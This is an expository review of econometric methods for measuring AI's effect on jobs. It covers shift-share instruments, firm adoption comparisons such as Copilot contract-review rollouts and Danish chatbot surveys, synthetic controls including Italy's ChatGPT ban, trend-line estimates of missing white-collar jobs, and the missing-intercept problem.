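*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2025) studies American commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. It measures local AI use by the growth of AI-related professions, and its instrument combines each industry's adoption of AI with local industry employment. Areas with more exposure to AI lost employment relative to others, mainly in services. Low-skilled and production workers lost most, while employment rose among the best paid. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so the results concern older kinds of AI. The employment shares are also generic, so the instrument may pick up other changes in the industries that adopted AI early.

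*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a shift-share method to regional labour markets. It acknowledges that it measures predicted exposure instead of actual adoption, that its validity depends on the initial industry and occupation shares, and that it only partly accounts for migration and commuting. It describes its analysis as "inherently associational", so its estimates should not count as effects of AI.

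In Europe, Henseke used a shift-share instrument to ask whether generative AI had changed the tasks people do. He divided workers who use computers into 344 groups, each made up of one broad occupation in one country. The instrument multiplied an occupation's exposure score by the country's average AI adoption rate, calculated without that group. It therefore predicted the highest adoption in exposed occupations in countries where many people use AI.

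| Change in the share of workers reporting each outcome, for 10 points more AI adoption | Technology removed some of their tasks | Technology created new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +1.9 points | +6.5 points |
| Allowing for differences between occupations and countries | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| With the instrument | −2.5 | +1.0 |

The strong association in the first row mostly reflects which occupations and countries use AI. Neither instrumented estimate is statistically significant, but the one for removed tasks is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.1 to +0.1 points, which is decent evidence that AI had not taken over many tasks by 2024. The interval for new tasks runs from about −2.2 to +4.2 points, so AI could have created many.

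Henseke relies on the shares, and the main threat is another cause that changes exposed occupations most in the countries that use AI most. Remote work is an obvious candidate. When he controlled for it, the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts adoption, dropped from 43.2 to 18.7. The instrument had therefore partly captured a wider move to digital work.

### Shocks that arrive at different times

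AI could supply many shocks if its abilities improved at different times for different tasks. Suppose AI became good at translation in 2023, at writing whole programs in 2025 and at bookkeeping in 2026. A region with many translators would have its largest shock in 2023, and a region with many bookkeepers would have its largest in 2026. If employment fell in that order, interest rates and remote work would be poor explanations, because they would need to have affected the same jobs in the same order. The order might match by chance with three shocks, but that would be much less likely with fifty.

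To build such an instrument, a researcher would test AI systems to measure how much they improved at each task in each quarter, without using employment data. The predicted regional shock would be the sum of these gains, weighted by each task's share of the region's work before the gains began.

One risk is that AI companies choose to develop abilities for work that is expensive or hard to recruit for, in which case the timing of AI's gains would be related to the state of the labour market. Researchers should check whether employment in an occupation was already changing before AI improved at its tasks, as Autor and colleagues did with areas that later faced Chinese competition. Another risk is that a new model often improves at hundreds of tasks at once, so the effective number of shocks may be closer to the number of major model releases than to the number of tasks.

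*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data to mid-2026, takes a step in this direction. It relates American employment to a "step-exposure" score for each occupation and tests whether the relationship shifted in the first quarter of 2025. From then on, employment of people under 30 was about 8% lower, relative to other occupations, for each standard deviation of exposure. Part-time employment was about 7% lower, while full-time employment hardly differed. The gap for young workers stays between about 6% and 10% when comparing only occupations in the same broad group or allowing for separate trends by industry.

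This is some evidence against explanations that affect a whole industry or a whole family of occupations. But a shift at one date is only one shock, and 2025 also brought immigration restrictions and federal spending cuts. The case for AI would be stronger if several AI improvements at different dates each preceded a fall in the occupations they affected.

Software suppliers could be another source of shocks. Greenstone and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of credit on local employment by combining each bank's share of the local market with an estimate of how much that bank changed its lending everywhere. A study of AI could do the same with suppliers of office software. The share would be the proportion of a region's firms that used each supplier in 2022, and the shift would be the date when the supplier added an AI assistant. Firms would have chosen their software before the assistants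 existed, and mostly for unrelated reasons, so these shares would be less generic than the number of office workers. The method would need many suppliers that added assistants on different dates, and it would fail if suppliers added AI first for customers who were already planning to cut staff.

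## Comparing firms and workers that adopt AI with those that do not

Comparisons of occupations or regions rely on predictions of where AI should matter, while adoption data show which firms and workers use it. With adoption data, researchers can compare two law offices that have the same mix of jobs but differ in whether they have bought an AI system. Interest rates and the weak market for graduates affect both offices, so this comparison avoids much of the distortion that comes from comparing lawyers with forklift drivers.

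The drawback of these comparisons is that firms and workers choose whether to adopt AI. AI will seem to create jobs if growing firms buy it first, or to destroy them if firms under pressure to cut costs do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider adopter comparisons promising, but cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) for this objection and three others: researchers often measure adoption poorly, firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI, and AI can affect firms that don't use it (general equilibrium effects).

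### Which firms adopt

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that firms have been able to buy since January 2023. The 5,414 firms in the study employ 38% of American programmers, and 62% of the firms had adopted Copilot by mid-2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

A simple comparison of adopters with other firms, before and after November 2022, gives contradictory results. Adopters' hiring of technical staff fell by 10.1% relative to other firms, which suggests that AI destroys jobs, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%, which suggests that it creates them. Both results come largely from 2021, when the future adopters hired unusually fast. Their later hiring looks low compared with that boom, and the people hired during it kept their headcount high.

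Other studies have found that adopters differ from other firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that the first American public companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger and more highly valued than others. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, links firms' use of remote work in 2021 and 2022 to how often their later job advertisements mention generative AI. Remote work may reduce junior hiring, so a comparison of adopters with other firms could attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

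Selection may also explain some positive results. Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues (2026) in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. The tool may have caused the extra hiring, or firms that were expanding anyway may have been more likely to buy it.

### The Danish surveys

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

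Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT. Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on users' earnings or hours by December 2024, and their confidence intervals rule out average effects above 2%. They also found no effect for daily users or for people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

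The 2% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for users' earnings already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT. The month-by-month estimates, which don't make this adjustment, rule out only effects above 3%. Older summaries, such as the review *AI and jobs* (2025), give a limit of about 1%, which comes from an earlier version of the study.

Comparing users with non-users can't show whether people lost their jobs because of AI, because the sample includes only people who were still working in the 11 occupations in June 2024. To study employment, Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared whole workplaces, using records that also cover staff who had left. They counted the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 43% of the total, as adopters. Total hours at these workplaces did not change relative to others, and the confidence interval again rules out effects above 2%.

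Early-career workers' share of employment in these occupations was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. It fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out an additional fall of more than a third of a point. An additional fall of that size at every encouraging workplace would have lowered the share across all workplaces by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the decline. Most of the Danish decline therefore came from something other than employers' promotion of chatbots.

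A limit of 2% on total hours is less informative than it sounds, because the largest plausible effect was also small. Meng and Chen report that American workers say generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If all of that time became lost employment, total hours would fall by about 2%. The gap between workplaces that encourage chatbot use and other workplaces would be smaller still, since people at both use chatbots.

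### Job advertisements as a sign of adoption

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used data on about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The relative decline in junior employment came from adopters hiring fewer juniors rather than losing more of them.

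This measure misses firms that give their staff chatbots without recruiting a specialist, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well it captures the use of such general tools. Misclassifying firms at random would shrink the estimated effect. But firms that recruit AI specialists probably also spend more on technology, and many technology firms had over-hired. Both factors could enlarge the estimate.

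The timing is also a reason for caution, because the gap opened within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised junior work around it. If these adopters resembled the buyers of GitHub Copilot, they had hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down in 2022, and that slowdown alone would shrink the junior workforce first. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, but that does not remove the effect of a hiring slowdown.

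### Employer encouragement as an instrument

Researchers can reduce the problem of workers choosing whether to use chatbots by studying only the part of their use that comes from employers' policies. Workers seldom set these policies, so employers' encouragement could serve as an instrumental variable. The Danish survey shows that chatbot use closely follows these policies.

| What the employer provides | Workers who have used a chatbot at work | Workers who use one daily |
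|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Dividing the effect of encouragement on an outcome by its effect on chatbot use gives the effect of using chatbots. Encouragement alone raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot by 35 percentage points. If it reduced a workplace's hours by at most 2%, the reduction for each additional user is at most 2% ÷ 0.35, or about 6%. Encouragement raised daily use by only 11 points, so if only daily use matters, the limit is about 18%. These figures are rough because some workplaces in both groups also had training or a company chatbot, but they show that the Danish result does not rule out sizeable effects on the people who use AI most.

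Humlum and Vestergaard applied the same idea to earnings and again found no effect. Encouragement may also coincide with other changes that affect jobs and pay. Encouraging firms were somewhat younger and more productive, but the firm characteristics in the data explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Ambition is harder to measure, and a manager who promotes chatbots may also be reorganising the work.

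### Exposure as an instrument

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026, of whom about 7,500 used generative AI at work. They compared occupations by the adoption rate predicted from each occupation's beta score, not by the rate workers reported. Struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, in which case reported use would be highest where jobs were already disappearing. An occupation with a beta 0.10 higher had an adoption rate about 3.4 percentage points higher.

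They used a continuous-treatment version of difference-in-differences, which gives each occupation a dose of AI instead of sorting occupations into treated and untreated groups:

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + b × (predicted adoption, after November 2022) + error

The coefficient b measures how much more the outcome changed in occupations with more predicted adoption. The usual difference-in-differences assumption has to hold at every level of exposure.

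Each 10 points of predicted adoption was associated with 2.7% fewer job advertisements and a 0.14-point higher monthly risk of moving from work into unemployment. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the data rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. However, the confidence interval for job loss includes an increase of 0.37 points, and the usual monthly risk is only about 1.1%. Job loss could therefore have risen by up to a third for each 10 points of predicted adoption.

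Although it draws on a survey of AI users, this is really a comparison by exposure. Predicted adoption is a rescaled beta score, so it ranks occupations exactly as beta does. Using beta directly gives a coefficient of −0.090 for advertisements, and dividing that by the link between beta and adoption gives the reported figure:

−0.090 ÷ 0.338 = −0.266

Using the survey changes the units of the estimate, but not its statistical significance or the possible confounders. Hartley and colleagues also tried Anthropic's observed exposure measure and found a significant 11% fall in advertisements for each 10 points of predicted adoption. They give this result less weight because the measure reflects actual use.

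Dividing the estimated effect of exposure by adoption is justified only if exposure affects jobs through adoption alone. If so, exposed jobs at firms that have not adopted AI should be doing as well as other jobs, but they don't seem to be. Raymond and Dillon found that the monthly hiring rate at firms that never bought GitHub Copilot fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. They attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to causes other than Copilot. In Denmark, early-career employment in exposed occupations fell about as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did, though many people at the former used chatbots anyway.

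Comparing countries is another test, because a gap caused by adoption should be wider where more people use AI. Norway ranks third in the world for AI use, according to Microsoft. Yet *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) compared young Norwegian workers across all occupations and found no clear decline in the most exposed fifth. The estimate is imprecise, and Norway's strong job protection may also help explain the result.

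Henseke's shift-share instrument combines exposure with differences in adoption between countries, so it is less likely to be biased by anything that affects exposed occupations equally in every country. But he measured whether technology in general had removed or created tasks, so his estimates could include the effects of technology other than AI, such as new accounting software.

### Firms that act before they adopt

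Suppose two insurers each employ 100 junior analysts. Both leave 10 posts unfilled because they expect AI to take over some of the work, but only one has bought an AI system. Comparing the two would show no effect, even though 20 jobs have gone because of expectations about AI. If only the adopter had cut back, and did so a year before buying the system, a comparison that measured job changes from the purchase onward would also miss the loss.

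Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that non-adopters reacting to AI in advance would push their estimates towards zero, and they list hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the Danish decline. There is little evidence on how often this happens, though employers in the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite did not change their hiring plans.

Workers can also respond to AI before it affects their jobs. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%, and those who did not use AI at work put it at 18%. If students avoid accounting because they fear losing their jobs to AI, the number of young accountants will fall both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, and comparing the two groups will miss the loss. Researchers could look for anticipation by regularly asking firms what they expect from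 AI as well as what they use. If hiring fell most at the non-adopters that expected the most from AI, anticipation would be a likely cause.

### Randomised and staggered rollouts

Assigning access to AI by lottery would solve the problem that firms and workers choose whether to adopt it, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. Researchers have run such experiments on workers. Henseke cites one by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which access to Microsoft's office assistant reduced the time people spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks. However, firms decide how many people to hire, so an experiment on hiring would have to randomise access across firms, which Raymond and Dillon consider generally infeasible.

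Raymond and Dillon used a staggered rollout, comparing firms that had reached their first contract review with GitHub after it launched its coding assistant for firms with those still waiting for theirs. GitHub's sales staff meet large customers at these reviews, and the dates were set before the launch. Each review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software, which makes it easier for a firm to adopt the tool then. Because the reviews fell in different months, a rise in interest rates affected both groups at the same time. Licence records showed exactly when each firm first bought the tool.

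Twelve months after its review, a firm was 19.3 points more likely to have adopted the tool, and its technical hiring was 7.6% lower, or 0.079 in logarithms. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of adoption:

−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41

This is a fall in hiring of about 34%. Quarterly data give a fall of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore better than the evidence on how much adoption reduced it. The estimate also applies only to firms that adopted because of a review. Firms that would have bought the tool anyway may have responded differently.

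Adopting AI cut the hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40% and did not change the number of experienced ones hired. The fall in hiring was concentrated among juniors in jobs with a lot of coding. Total technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Raymond and Dillon tested several other explanations. A general hiring freeze would have reduced the hiring of accountants, but reviews did not. Firms also weren't timing their purchases before a review. About 4% of those without the tool bought it each month until the month of the review, when the rate jumped. Reviews held before the launch had no effect on hiring, which counts against annual budgeting as the cause. But that test covers only the first two quarters after a review, and the fall in hiring after the launch appeared mainly in the third and fourth, so the test could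 have missed a delayed effect of budgeting.

The American and Danish results can be reconciled. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study employs 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means about 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 0.16% of technical staff. The Danish estimates rule out only changes in monthly hiring and departures larger than 0.5% of employment, so they could not have detected a cut that small.

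Even with staggered timing, the comparison misses any cut in hiring that both groups made in anticipation, since firms waiting for a review also knew that AI was coming. It also measures only a relative effect, because a waiting firm may recruit the graduates whom an adopter turns down. The comparison ends once every firm has had its review, which limits this study to roughly the first year.

A software company could improve on the design by randomly choosing which customers get a large discount first. If the discount raised adoption by 60 percentage points instead of 19, the estimate would be about three times as precise with the same number of firms. Repeating the experiment with each major release would show whether the effect grows as AI improves.

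## Building a synthetic control

Firms waiting for a contract review were a ready-made comparison group for firms that had already had one, but often no such group exists. If one country bans chatbots, there may be no other country with a similar enough history to compare it with. Researchers can then build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several unaffected units, with the weights chosen to match the affected unit's history before the change. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterwards.

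### Choosing the weights

Here is the percentage of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job in four invented countries. AI reaches country A at the start of year 4 and never reaches the others.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 57 | 56 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| C | 70 | 66 | 68 | 67 |
| D | 36 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Synthetic A (0.75 × B + 0.25 × C) | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |

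The researcher looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ over years 1 to 3 of (A − w₁ × B − w₂ × C − w₃ × D)²

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The best weights are 0.75 for B, 0.25 for C and zero for D, which reproduce A's history exactly. In year 4 synthetic A is at 55% and real A is at 52%, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 3 points. An ordinary difference-in-differences that gave B, C and D equal weight would estimate a loss of 4 points.

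Real data never match this neatly. A close match over three years could be luck, so a close match over many years is better evidence that the weighted units respond to the same trends and recessions as the affected one. But matching accounts only for causes that already affected the data in those years. For example, two occupations that moved together while credit was cheap may diverge once it becomes expensive.

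### Judging the gap by placebo

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) studied an anti-smoking law that raised California's cigarette tax in 1989. They built a synthetic California from Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs a year per person than the synthetic state. To judge whether this gap could have arisen by chance, the economists repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states as if that state had passed the law, which has become the standard method.

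A placebo gap means little if the synthetic version fitted poorly from the start. In the invented example, C has the highest employment, so no average of B and D can match it. Its gap is 16 points in year 4, but the gap also averaged 16 points in the earlier years. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's average squared gap after the law by its average squared gap before it. California had the highest ratio of the 39 states, which would happen by chance one time in 39, or 2.6%.

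This test needs many countries. With only four, A would rank first by chance a quarter of the time, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25, however large the effect of AI. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 20 countries.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

If A's rates had been 80, 82, 81 and then 77, no weighted average of the other countries could have matched them, because none of the others was ever above 70. Arkhangelsky and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem by combining the two methods:

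effect = (A after − A before) − (weighted others after − weighted others before)

With the same weights as above, the average of B and C would be 25 points below A in every earlier year and 22 points below it in year 4, so the estimated loss is again 3 points. The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the unaffected units' later outcomes. In monthly employment data, the lockdown months of spring 2020 would probably get little weight.

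Synthetic difference-in-differences therefore relaxes both of the older assumptions. The affected unit doesn't have to match its comparison in level, and only the weighted units, rather than all of them, have to share its trend. The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. On the Californian data, ordinary difference-in-differences gives an average fall of about 27 packs a year, the synthetic control about 20, and synthetic difference-in-differences about 16.

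### Few units without AI

Abadie and colleagues left out of their comparison group 11 states that had adopted their own tobacco programmes or raised their cigarette taxes sharply. Applying the same rule to AI would leave hardly any countries to compare with. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access to ChatGPT. A synthetic Germany made from these countries would be unconvincing, and China has strong AI models of its own.

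Using partly affected units distorts the estimate. Suppose AI had also reached B and lowered its rate by one point. Without AI, B's rate in year 4 would have been 52, synthetic A's would have been 55.75, and the true loss in A would be 3.75 points rather than the estimated 3. If AI had instead created jobs in B, the estimated loss would be too large.

Researchers who study a single country have to build the comparison from occupations that are less exposed to AI. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) did this with synthetic difference-in-differences and found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. That could mean AI made these workers more productive. But average earnings also rise when firms stop hiring beginners, who are paid least, so the result is compatible with the loss of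 junior jobs in the payroll data. The exposure scores are also based on logs of Claude use from after ChatGPT's release, and job losses may already have affected that use.

### Comparing the present with the past

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, avoids the shortage of unaffected units by also comparing the economy with its own past. It tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, and tests whether the mix has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. For example, if three occupations' shares of jobs went from 50%, 30% and 20% to 47%, 31% and 22%, three in every hundred workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

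*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mix had changed by early 2026, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption. People whose jobs were highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer either. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 reached much the same conclusion, finding no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that changes in the mix had followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

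This is good evidence against a large, economy-wide upheaval from any cause. It is much weaker evidence about beginners, because they can lose many jobs without changing the mix much, and unemployment figures by occupation often miss them. The counterfactual is the past pace of change, so the comparison could miss an effect of AI if some other source of change had slowed at the same time. Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, told Rogelberg that the results could change and that a recession might push firms to adopt AI on a large scale.

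### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Synthetic controls need one affected unit and many similar unaffected ones, which a ban in one country provides. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, built a synthetic Italy from the other EU countries to see whether people got round Italy's ChatGPT ban. They used a statistical model of the other countries' data to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a relative scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that also hides users' locations, rose by about 9%.

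To measure the effect on work, the study compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

That figure depends on very few people. The sample included about 960 such programmers in Italy, of whom about 23 would publish a release on a normal day, so the fall means roughly a dozen fewer did so each day. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

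The final version of the study, published in 2024, reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample to over 36,000 programmers, added Spain and used broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect of the ban on output. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of recording any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. ChatGPT's faulty answers may have been slowing them down. Two placebo tests, one that assumed the ban began a week earlier and one that used the same season of 2022, mostly found no effect.

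Lifting a ban provides another test, because a change caused by losing ChatGPT should reverse when access returns. *Beyond Code* (2025) applies this test to Italy's ban, using weekly GitHub activity to estimate separate effects for the ban and its end, with programmers in France or Portugal as the comparison.

The ban is a clean test of how losing one tool for a few days affected programmers' output, but a poor test of AI's effect on employment. Kreitmeir and Raschky compare only four working days on each side of the ban, because Easter followed, and they say their results cover only the very short run. GitHub Copilot remained available, and the block was fairly easy to get round. Above all, AI would affect jobs through slow decisions about how many graduates to recruit, how to divide up the work and what to study. An employer that had cut its graduate intake because of AI would not restore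 it for a ban that might end within weeks. Even the short-run result may not carry over to today's systems, which are far more capable than the chatbot of early 2023.

### Online forums

Differences in access between countries have been more useful for studying websites. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) studied Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other forums.

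The result is convincing partly because asking a chatbot is a direct substitute for posting a question, so the effect could appear within months. But the fall in questions doesn't show that programmers lost jobs, since they may have kept working and found their answers elsewhere.

### Trend lines and missing jobs

A trend line is a much simpler counterfactual than a synthetic control because it uses only the affected group's own past. The November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing, a shortfall of about 4.5% from the 2005 to 2019 trend. Its researchers caution that AI may not explain all of it.

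Levanon, the institute's chief economist, published a figure twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. From 2015 to 2019, employment in information, finance, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. Extending that rate to February 2026 gives a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8%. He calls the figure an approximation and says it doesn't prove AI is the only cause.

The starting year probably accounts for much of the difference. The years from 2005 to 2019 include the 2008–09 recession, which lowers average growth, while the economy grew throughout 2015 to 2019. The two figures also cover different sets of jobs. Levanon's figures imply about 34.5 million actual jobs, compared with 31.9 million in the November report.

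The effect of the assumed growth rate can be calculated from employment in these sectors. Levanon's figures imply about 33.4 million jobs in December 2019. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment peaked at about 35.2 million in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026.

| Assumed growth after 2019 | Employment at the November 2022 peak | Employment in February 2026 |
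|---|---|---|
| 1.9% a year | on the trend line | 3.0 million below |
| 1.5% | 0.3 million above | 2.1 million below |
| 1.0% | 0.8 million above | 1.0 million below |
| 0.5% | 1.3 million above | on the trend line |

Levanon argues that these sectors did not over-hire during the pandemic, because employment only returned to its trend by late 2022. The table shows that this conclusion depends on which trend is assumed. If normal growth was 1% a year, firms had 800,000 more workers at the peak than that trend implies, and part of the later fall was a correction.

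He also argues that a temporary cause would produce a shrinking gap, whereas this one keeps widening. But a trend line that is too steep also produces a widening gap. At 1.9% a year, the line rises by about 700,000 jobs annually, so the gap grows by that much each year if employment stays flat. Retirements and lower immigration are reasons to expect slower growth than before 2020, with or without AI.

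The projection's start date also matters. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), white-collar employment peaked in April 2023 after growing by an average of 49,000 jobs a month for a decade, and has since fallen by about 700,000. Extending the earlier growth rate from April 2023 gives a shortfall of about 2.8 million jobs by autumn 2026, but starting at a peak guarantees that what follows looks like a decline.

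Levanon's best evidence for AI is that output in these sectors kept growing while employment did not, which is hard to explain by weak demand for their services. But firms getting more work out of staff they had hired too freely could also produce this pattern. Irwin and Brown make a more useful comparison in the November report. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. That average includes the hiring boom, however, so some of the fall may be a correction after the boom.

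One placebo test for a trend line is to extend the trend for jobs that AI affects less. *A 'jobless profit boom' has cemented a permanent loss in payrolls* (Ma, 2025) reports that private-sector employment as a whole was 5% below its pre-pandemic trend in late 2025. If the causes of that shortfall affected white-collar work equally, they account for 5 of Levanon's 8 points, leaving 3 points, or about 1.1 million jobs. The true remainder would be somewhat larger, because white-collar jobs are part of the private-sector total and pull it down. It would still include the effects of remote work and of interest rates on office employers.

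## What an estimate implies for the whole economy

Most estimates of AI's effect on jobs compare one group of workers with another, but the public debate is mostly about the national total. People who infer the total from these estimates often make the mistake of treating the gap between two groups as a number of lost jobs, or of taking "no significant effect" to mean that AI had no effect.

### A gap with no lost jobs

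Suppose 100 people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 work in unexposed jobs, and then ten move from exposed to unexposed jobs. Employment falls by 10% in the exposed jobs and rises by 10% in the unexposed ones, a gap of 20 percentage points, although all 200 people still have jobs.

The gap is an 18% shortfall (90 ÷ 110 is 82%), close to the 19% in the payroll study of young workers. Someone who read it as a loss would report 20 missing jobs, because the comparison counts each mover twice.

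### How many lost jobs the payroll gap could mean

In the payroll data, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57% of young workers. The number of young workers fell by 11% in those occupations and grew by 10% in the rest, so the total fell by only about 2%.

If employment would have grown by 10% everywhere without AI, 12 jobs are missing. If some of the people in less exposed jobs would otherwise have had exposed ones, fewer are missing. The table is based on the assumptions that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, and that AI affected the less exposed jobs only by moving people into them.

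| People per 100 who took a less exposed job because of AI | Growth in young employment without AI | Jobs per 100 lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10% | 12 |
| 2.6 | +4% | 6 |
| 5.2 | −2% | 0 |

Every row exactly matches the employment figures in the payroll data. Each person who moved reduces the estimated loss by about 2.3 jobs, so five movers in every 100 young workers could explain the whole gap with no jobs lost.

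The bottom row is not very plausible. It implies that young people's employment would have fallen 2% without AI, while employment grew in every older age group in the sample, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40. But young people depend on new hiring, which slowed throughout the economy, so their employment could well have grown by less than 10% even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in the rate at which young workers switch between exposure groups. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, job-switching and job-finding rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure than for others. Neither result suggests that people are leaving exposed jobs in large numbers for other work, which favours the top rows of the table.

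However, most of the young people affected never had an exposed job to leave. If they took less exposed work, they belong in the table's first column, but a count of job switches doesn't include them. To count them, researchers would need data on what people studied and where they first found work. The LinkedIn profiles that Frank and colleagues used contain such data, but the shift they show away from exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release.

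Even the top row implies a fairly small effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the payroll sample, so 12 lost jobs per 100 of them would be less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

### Effects that reach every group

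Comparing two groups removes anything that affects both equally. Researchers want this when the common influence is a recession, but it also removes any effect that AI has on everyone. The change in a group's employment has two parts:

change in employment = common change + b × the group's exposure

Comparing groups gives an estimate of b. AI's national effect is b times average exposure, plus AI's own contribution to the common change. The data show only the total common change, which also includes the effects of interest rates, immigration and everything else. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

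Suppose average exposure is 40% and a group's employment falls by 1% for every 10 points of exposure. If AI has no effect common to all groups, it reduces national employment by 4%. If AI also makes goods cheaper, and the extra demand raises employment in every group by 3%, the national loss is 1%. If people who lose work to AI instead cut their spending enough to lower employment in every group by 2%, the loss is 6%. The employment gap between more and less exposed groups is the same in all three cases.

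Some evidence suggests that common effects matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied labour demand inside firms, using an instrument based on the universities from which each firm had historically recruited. They found that demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises. The fall is smaller if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. But firms that adopted AI became more productive, and this raised their employment across all occupations. A comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations would have missed this gain. They conclude that the two effects roughly cancelled out and that AI's overall effect was modest.

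Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) explain how the two effects arise. Automatic telephone switching eliminated operators' work and sharply reduced demand for them. A tool that fills in academic economists' expense reports would take over a small part of their work and leave them more time for the rest. Either kind of automation can also raise productivity enough to increase demand for workers in occupations whose work it doesn't automate, which researchers tend to use as the comparison group.

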